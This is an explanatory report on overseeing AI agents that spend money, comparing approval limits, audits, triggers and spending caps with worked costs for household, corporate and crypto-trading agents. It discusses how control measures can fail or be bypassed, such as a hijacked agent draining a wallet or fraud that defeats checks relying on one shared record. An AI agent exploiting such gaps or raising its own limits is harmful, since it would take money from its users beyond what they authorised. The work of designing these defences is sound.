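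A falling catch rate can make an agent look as if it is improving. If reviewers found five errors last quarter and three this quarter, the agent may have become more accurate, or the catch rate may have dropped from 80% to 48% while the number of actual errors stayed the same. The company can find out which happened by planting errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Until it knows, it should not use the reviewers' results to justify a higher limit.

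Each tightening needs a written condition for ending it, such as two months of audits with no more than three errors in total. Otherwise, everyone may be reluctant to relax control after an incident, and temporary limits will become permanent.

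## Choosing a design, with three cases compared

Rules for loosening and tightening control adjust a design already chosen. The five questions below help with choosing one. They are best asked in order, because an early answer can rule out a design before anyone spends time estimating its cost.

### What do rules already fix?

Law, contracts and the products themselves often determine part of the design. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Wallet requires a face or fingerprint check for every purchase, so a household that uses it cannot yet let its agent buy things alone. Some sellers refuse outside agents. Amazon blocks them, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, and Engadget lists Delta and United among companies that ban purchases by agents.

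Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab limit outside agents too, letting them read account data but not move customers' money. In Singapore, the central bank's new guidelines on AI risk will apply to banks from October 2027. A bank with payment agents will then have to list them in an inventory, assess their risks and show that its board oversees them.

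If a rule requires approval, the principal has to provide it even when the calculation doesn't justify it. The other questions then determine what oversight to add. This question also covers liability rules.

### Can the principal undo a payment, and when does an error show?

These two questions are most useful when asked together. A reviewer with the right records can spot a duplicate invoice before the payment goes out, but can't tell that a chair is flimsy until it arrives.

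| | A reviewer can recognise the error beforehand | The error shows only later |
|---|---|---|
| The principal can get the money back | Approval or audit, whichever costs less | Audit before the reversal window closes |
| The money is gone | Approval or a fixed rule before payment | A low limit on the amount, or no delegation |

The bottom right cell is the difficult one. If a caterer demands a nonrefundable deposit and then cooks badly, neither a reviewer nor an auditor could have helped. The principal can limit how much the agent may risk this way or make the decision personally. Changing the terms so that the payment is recoverable is often easier, for example by paying with a card or after delivery.

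Cross reports a view from an industry roundtable in Bangkok that checking payments afterwards is too slow, so control has to come from the permissions set before an agent starts. This is right for payments that nobody can reverse. For purchases with a 30-day returns policy, relying only on permissions would mean losing refunds that a weekly check could secure. Setting permissions also requires evidence, much of which comes from audits.

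### How many reviews can people do well?

The earlier answers may call for more reviews than the staff can handle. Two people who each check ten payments a day can do about 400 a month. If the queue is longer, the company should rank payments by the loss that a review prevents on average:

| Payment | Loss prevented per $10 review |
|---|---|
| Above $10,000 | $100 |
| $100 to $1,000, flagged by a trigger | $37 |
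| $2,500 to $10,000 | $18 |
| $1,000 to $2,500 | $6 |
| Under $100, flagged by a trigger | $4 |

Reviewing a flagged $350 payment is more useful than reviewing a routine $5,000 one, because about a quarter of the flagged payments are wrong. An approval limit alone would never send the $350 payment to a reviewer. If people still can't check all the payments worth reviewing, an AI reviewer can check them first and refer the doubtful ones to a person.

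### Could one fault repeat across thousands of payments?

If errors are independent, a month's losses stay fairly close to the average, and the break-even formula gives a sensible approval limit. But a repeated fault can cost far more than any single payment. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure early in a task and then orders far too much or too little in later steps. Someone who saw only one of those orders might find it reasonable.

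An agent may repeat the same mistake, which favors controls that count across payments, such as spending caps, rolling totals and breakers, together with audits to find the cause. Every design should include at least a cap, because software does the counting at little cost and it is hard to show that an agent could never repeat a mistake.

### What each design prevents, detects, costs and misses

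The figures here are for the purchasing company's 10,000 monthly payments at a 1% error rate.

| Design | Prevents | Detects | Costs a month | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic execution under fixed rules | Errors that someone wrote a rule against | Attempts to break those rules | Almost nothing | Bad purchases that satisfy every rule |
| Approval above $1,000 | 80% of errors in the 300 largest payments | Errors in those 300 payments | $3,000, plus delays | All 97 errors in smaller payments |
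| Random audit of 300 automatic payments | Repeats of any fault it uncovers, and some cheating by suppliers | About three of the 97 errors, and the overall error rate | $3,000 | Most one-off errors |
| Trigger on all automatic payments | About 54 of the 97 errors | Payments that look unusual | $2,600 | Errors that look normal |
| Spending cap and breaker | Losses beyond the cap | Sudden surges in spending | Almost nothing, unless they stop good payments | Slow faults that stay below the cap |

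Every row leaves a gap that another row can partly fill. However, filling every gap can cost more than the errors do.

### What the combinations cost

| Design | Reviews and audits | Remaining loss | Total a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | $0 | $11,275 | $11,275 |
| Approval above $1,000 | $3,000 | $5,915 | $8,915 |
| The same, with 300 audits | $6,000 | $5,915 | $11,915 |
| The same, with 300 audits and a trigger on all automatic payments | $8,600 | $3,353 | $11,953 |
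| Approval above $1,000, 100 audits, trigger on payments of $100 to $1,000 | $4,456 | $4,249 | $8,705 |
| Approval above $2,500, 100 audits, trigger on payments of $100 to $2,500 | $2,996 | $4,537 | $7,533 |

Requiring approval for payments above $1,000 clearly pays for itself. Adding 300 audits and a trigger on every automatic payment brings the total to about $11,950, which is more than the company would lose with no oversight. These two additions cost about $36,500 a year, and preventing ordinary errors does not justify that expense.

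The audits and trigger can still be worth buying as insurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a fault that spends $45,000 a day, with nothing recoverable. If they reveal the fault after 3 days instead of 11, they save $360,000 when it happens, or $36,000 a year on average, which roughly covers their cost. If the company could recover half the money, the yearly chance of a fault would have to be about 20% to cover the same cost.

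A working daily cap weakens this argument, because the cap and its alert should reveal a fault of that size on the first day. Audits are more useful against faults that waste too little each day to trigger either one. If a fault wastes $5,000 a day, finding it after 10 days instead of 82 also saves $360,000.

Audits can also pay for themselves if the company uses what it learns from them to reduce errors. If audits were the only control, they would recover their $3,000 cost if the resulting fixes cut errors by 27%. If transactions above $1,000 already need approval, there is less loss left to prevent, so the fixes would have to cut errors by 51%. For 100 audits in the $8,705 design, a cut of about 24% is enough.

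The two cheapest designs in the table save money by leaving out reviews that prevent little. Both leave alarms on payments under $100 unreviewed unless several occur together, and the last also replaces routine approval of payments between $1,000 and $2,500 with a trigger. The company should confirm that the trigger performs as well as assumed before giving up those approvals.

An AI reviewer could do better than any of these designs. At the rates Anthropic measured on coding actions, it would reduce the total to about $5,000 a month, excluding its running costs. The company should first run the AI alongside its existing reviewers to see whether those rates hold for invoices.

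### How controls interfere with one another

The totals assume that one control does not affect another. In practice they share staff and records.

Triggers can overload the people who approve large payments. With a trigger on every automatic payment, the monthly queue grows from 300 to 560, too many for two reviewers to check carefully. If they hurry and their catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, they would prevent about $5,940 of losses, compared with $5,360 from the original 300 reviews. The extra reviews would cost $2,600 and prevent only about $580 more in losses. At a catch rate of 54%, the trigger would prevent no additional losses. The company can avoid much of this problem by assigning separate reviewers to alarms, or at least by putting the largest payments at the front of the queue.

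Good reviewers can also make the agent look more accurate than it is. If the agent gets 1% of large payments wrong and reviewers stop 80% of those errors, an audit of the payments that went out will find an error rate of about 0.2%. Putting that figure into the break-even formula gives an approval limit of $12,500. A company that adopted this limit would remove the reviews that had kept the error rate low. To measure the agent's own accuracy, the company has to add the errors that reviewers stopped to those the auditors found.

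Several controls can fail together if they rely on the same record. The software that checks a supplier's account number, the clerk who approves the invoice and the auditor who examines it later may all look in the supplier directory. A fraudster who gets a false account into the directory would pass all three checks. At least one of the checks should use a separate source, such as a call to the phone number in the original contract.

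Refusing a purchase can set off more alarms. Suppose a price trigger holds an order for an expensive desk, and the agent tries nine other sellers who charge just as much. Ten price alarms in an hour are enough to trip the company's breaker, which then delays unrelated payments such as the electricity bill. Counting all attempts to meet one request as a single alarm would prevent this. The breaker should still count total attempts, since an agent stuck in a loop also keeps retrying.

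The company also has to decide which control takes priority when two conflict. If an employee has approved a courier's charges for the whole month, a charge with new bank details could go through because of the approval or be stopped by the trigger. IMDA describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent handles this in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. A user can permanently approve a type of command, but the software prompts the user again if a later command of that type looks suspicious. Payments should work the same way, so that a standing approval removes routine questions but does not switch off a trigger.

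Agents with different goals can create similar conflicts. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer service agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent blocks refunds above a set amount. At the purchasing company, one agent might cancel orders that exceed a department's budget while another reorders the same goods because stock is low. Both agents are working as intended, and approving or refusing individual orders will not end the loop. Someone has to decide whether the budget or the stock level takes priority.

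### The answers in three cases

| Question | Household shopping agent | Company purchasing agent | Agent that trades or sends digital currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do rules fix? | Some wallets require approval of every purchase | Banks may bar the agent from moving money itself | The platform may leave all losses with the user |
| Can the principal undo a payment? | Usually, through the shop's returns policy | Often for cards, less often for transfers | No, except by persuading the recipient |
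| When does an error show? | Often when the parcel arrives | Often before payment, if the records are good | Before payment for a wrong address, later for a bad trade |
| How many reviews can people do well? | A few a week | About 200 a month for each reviewer | Very few, because prices move while the agent waits |
| Could one fault repeat? | Yes, up to the card's limit | Yes, across thousands of payments | Yes, many times before anyone looks |
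| Main control | Returns, with a weekly look at the orders | Approval of large or flagged payments, and audits | Fixed limits outside the agent |

### A household shopping agent

Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced Agent Profiles, which the company planned to launch in November. A customer registers each AI agent as a separate profile and either approves every purchase or lets the agent buy alone up to a limit, such as $50. According to The Straits Times, Walmart lists the agent's purchases separately from the customer's own, and the customer can delete the profile at any time. iProUP's *Walmart lanza agentes de IA que podrán hacer las compras* reports that the usual returns policy still applies if the agent orders the wrong thing.

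Whether it is worth approving every purchase depends on what the agent buys. Suppose it makes 40 routine purchases a month, mostly groceries and household goods, and gets 5% of them wrong. Approving each one takes a minute. If the household catches 60% of the errors, about the share people caught in Yan's experiment, it spends 40 minutes a month to avoid 1.2 returns. At 20 minutes per return, avoiding them saves only 24 minutes.

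Higher prices change the result because some returns fail. Suppose the household values its time at $20 an hour and cannot get its money back on one return in ten. A one-minute review costs 33 cents and has a 3% chance of preventing an error, so it is worthwhile if an error costs at least about $11. The time spent on a return makes up $6.67 of that, and the risk of a failed return must make up the other $4.44. That risk costs a tenth of the price on average, so review becomes worthwhile at a price of about $44, and Walmart's $50 setting is close to the right limit. If the household cannot return a purchase, an error loses the whole price and the limit falls to about $11.

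Open-ended shopping needs more approval. In Visa's test of 22 agents, 43% of purchases did not suit the user. If the household could catch 60% of those, a one-minute check would prevent an error about a quarter of the time, so every such purchase should require its approval. ChatGPT Wallet's stricter design therefore makes sense for someone whose agent is choosing a television, but is mostly a nuisance for someone reordering washing powder. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reports that OpenAI plans to add spending limits and advance approval for particular products, which would let users treat the two kinds of purchase differently.

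A reasonable design for this household has these settings:

- The agent reorders returnable goods costing up to $50 without asking.
- A person approves new kinds of goods, subscriptions, new delivery addresses, and anything nonreturnable above about $10.
- Someone looks through the agent's orders once a week, early enough to send things back.
- The agent pays with a separate card that has a monthly limit, since 40 orders of $49 would come to $1,960.

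Walmart's settings do not allow different rules for groceries and televisions within one profile. A household with two assistants could mostly work around this by giving one a $50 limit for groceries and requiring approval for everything the other buys.

The weekly check matters because shops and card issuers put much of the responsibility on the customer. Target's terms make customers responsible for reviewing what their agent does and do not guarantee that it will act as they intend, though a spokesperson said the standard returns policy covers purchases made through Google's Gemini, according to TechSpot. Walmart compares setting up an Agent Profile to adding an authorised user to a credit card. That is a reason for caution, because the cardholder normally has to pay for whatever an authorised user buys.

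Card issuers may eventually cover some of these mistakes. In April 2026, American Express promised that it would "in the future" protect eligible customers from charges caused by registered agents' errors. The agent must first send the company a record of what the customer asked for. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) describes the system for creating that record. The customer approves instructions such as the merchant and maximum budget, and the system turns them into a token, which the agent exchanges for a payment credential. As of October, the system had no live integrations.

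The planned protection also has limits. Customers must first try to return the goods where possible, and claims may fail if the request was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice". A household that asks for "black running shoes, size 10, under $80" would be more likely to get the right shoes than one that asks for nice shoes, and would have a better claim if it didn't.

### The company purchasing agent

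The company can't return everything it buys, and it pays many large invoices by bank transfer. Its reviewers can spot many bad payments beforehand by checking them against orders, invoices and delivery notes. The case for requiring approval of large payments is therefore much stronger than it is for the household.

The company should start by requiring approval for payments above $1,000, because it has not yet measured the agent's error rate. For the first three months, it should also audit 300 automatic payments a month and apply a trigger to payments between $100 and $1,000. This costs about $10,705 a month in reviews, audits and remaining losses. That is more than approval alone costs, but the extra money mainly pays for measuring the error rate.

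If the 900 audits find 14 or fewer errors, the company can raise the limit to $2,500, extend the trigger to that amount and cut the audits to 100 a month. These changes lower the expected total to $7,533. If the audits find more errors, the company keeps the limit at $1,000 and fixes the causes first. Payments above $10,000 still need approval in either case.

The risk tiers add as many as 230 reviews a month of small payments with a serious warning sign, such as an irreversible transfer to an unknown payee. These reviews cost up to $2,300. The totals above exclude both this cost and the repeated frauds that the reviews are meant to prevent. With 300 large payments and 46 alarms, the queue comes to about 576 at the start. The company needs three reviewers for this queue and someone outside the purchasing team to do the audits.

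The company's bank may refuse to let an outside agent move money, so an employee should release the transfers, with a second approval at the bank for those above $10,000. For smaller purchases, the company can give each agent its own virtual card, as the payments processor FIS advocates, according to Cross. The daily cap and breaker apply from the first day.

### An agent that trades or sends digital currency

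A transfer of digital currency can become final within seconds, and there may be no bank or card issuer to call. Gong expects agents to experiment first in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain provide services such as lending and exchange. Software can use these services without the account or identity checks that a bank requires. Gong argues for widening the range of actions people can safely delegate, rather than giving agents as much freedom as possible.

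Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, offers a product for this purpose called Coinbase for Agents. On 11 November 2026 it added Agent Controls, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* describes three settings: a maximum size for each trade, a limit on the total traded in 24 hours, and an auto-stop that halts trading when the portfolio has lost a chosen percentage. A setting for choosing which kinds of asset an agent may trade is due later.

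Coinbase enforces the limits on its own servers, and the user changes them through an account protected by a password and a second security check, so the agent cannot raise its own limits. Coinbase says users bear the risk of their agents' transactions, so any losses from a limit set too high fall on the user rather than the exchange.

Trades and transfers need different limits because they lose money in different ways. A trade exchanges one asset for another of similar value, so a pointless $100 trade loses perhaps $1 in fees and price differences, while a $100 transfer to the wrong address loses the full amount. Suppose a user gives an agent a $10,000 portfolio and a daily limit of $1,000. A faulty agent that keeps buying and selling the same coin up to the limit would lose about $10 a day. If the same limit applied to transfers, a hijacked agent could lose the full $1,000.

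Human approval adds little protection for trades, because a reviewer is unlikely to know whether a coin will rise and the price can move during the review. The trading limits work better, and each one covers a weakness in another. With a $100 maximum per trade and no daily limit, an agent that made one pointless trade a minute would lose $500 in a little over eight hours before a 5% auto-stop halted it. A daily limit of $1,000 would spread the same loss over 50 days, giving the user time to notice.

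These controls can also work against each other. Auto-stop prevents new trades but does not sell what the agent already holds, so the portfolio can lose more than the auto-stop percentage. If the agent has put the whole portfolio into a coin that falls 20%, the user can lose $2,000 despite a 5% threshold, because the agent can no longer sell once auto-stop triggers. A daily limit could cause the same problem if it counts sales as well as purchases. The user therefore needs to be able to sell without the agent.

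Transfers do suit human approval, because a person can check the address before the money leaves. None of the Coinbase trading settings restricts where money goes. That matters for tools such as Coinbase Wallet MCP, which, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Wallet MCP for AI-Agent Blockchain Transactions* (2026), lets agents start blockchain transactions and send funds. An agent that sends money should have a list of approved addresses that it cannot edit. A person should approve each new address, whatever the amount, because the agent can pay an approved address repeatedly.

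Users cannot approve each of the tiny payments agents make to one another, which average about five cents. An agent that makes 1,000 such payments a day spends about $50, so the user can give it a wallet that holds $50 and refill it each morning after software compares the payments with the services received. The wallet also needs its own limit on transfers, in case strangers add money to it, as they did to Lobstar Wilde's.

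IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with few built-in security controls, also applies here. IMDA recommends against using the software as it comes for financial transactions, and prefers several agents with narrow roles to one with unrestricted access. A user could let one agent trade but not send money, and give another a small wallet for payments. An attacker who hijacked only the trading agent could then not transfer the portfolio to their own wallet.

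Audits cannot recover this money, but they can show whether the agent should keep trading. Each month, the user can compare the portfolio, after fees, with what it would have been worth if the agent had made no trades. The same comparison helps explain the loss after an auto-stop. If the whole market has fallen by 5%, the agent may have done nothing wrong. If prices have barely moved, its trades probably caused the loss, and the user should find out how before switching it back on.
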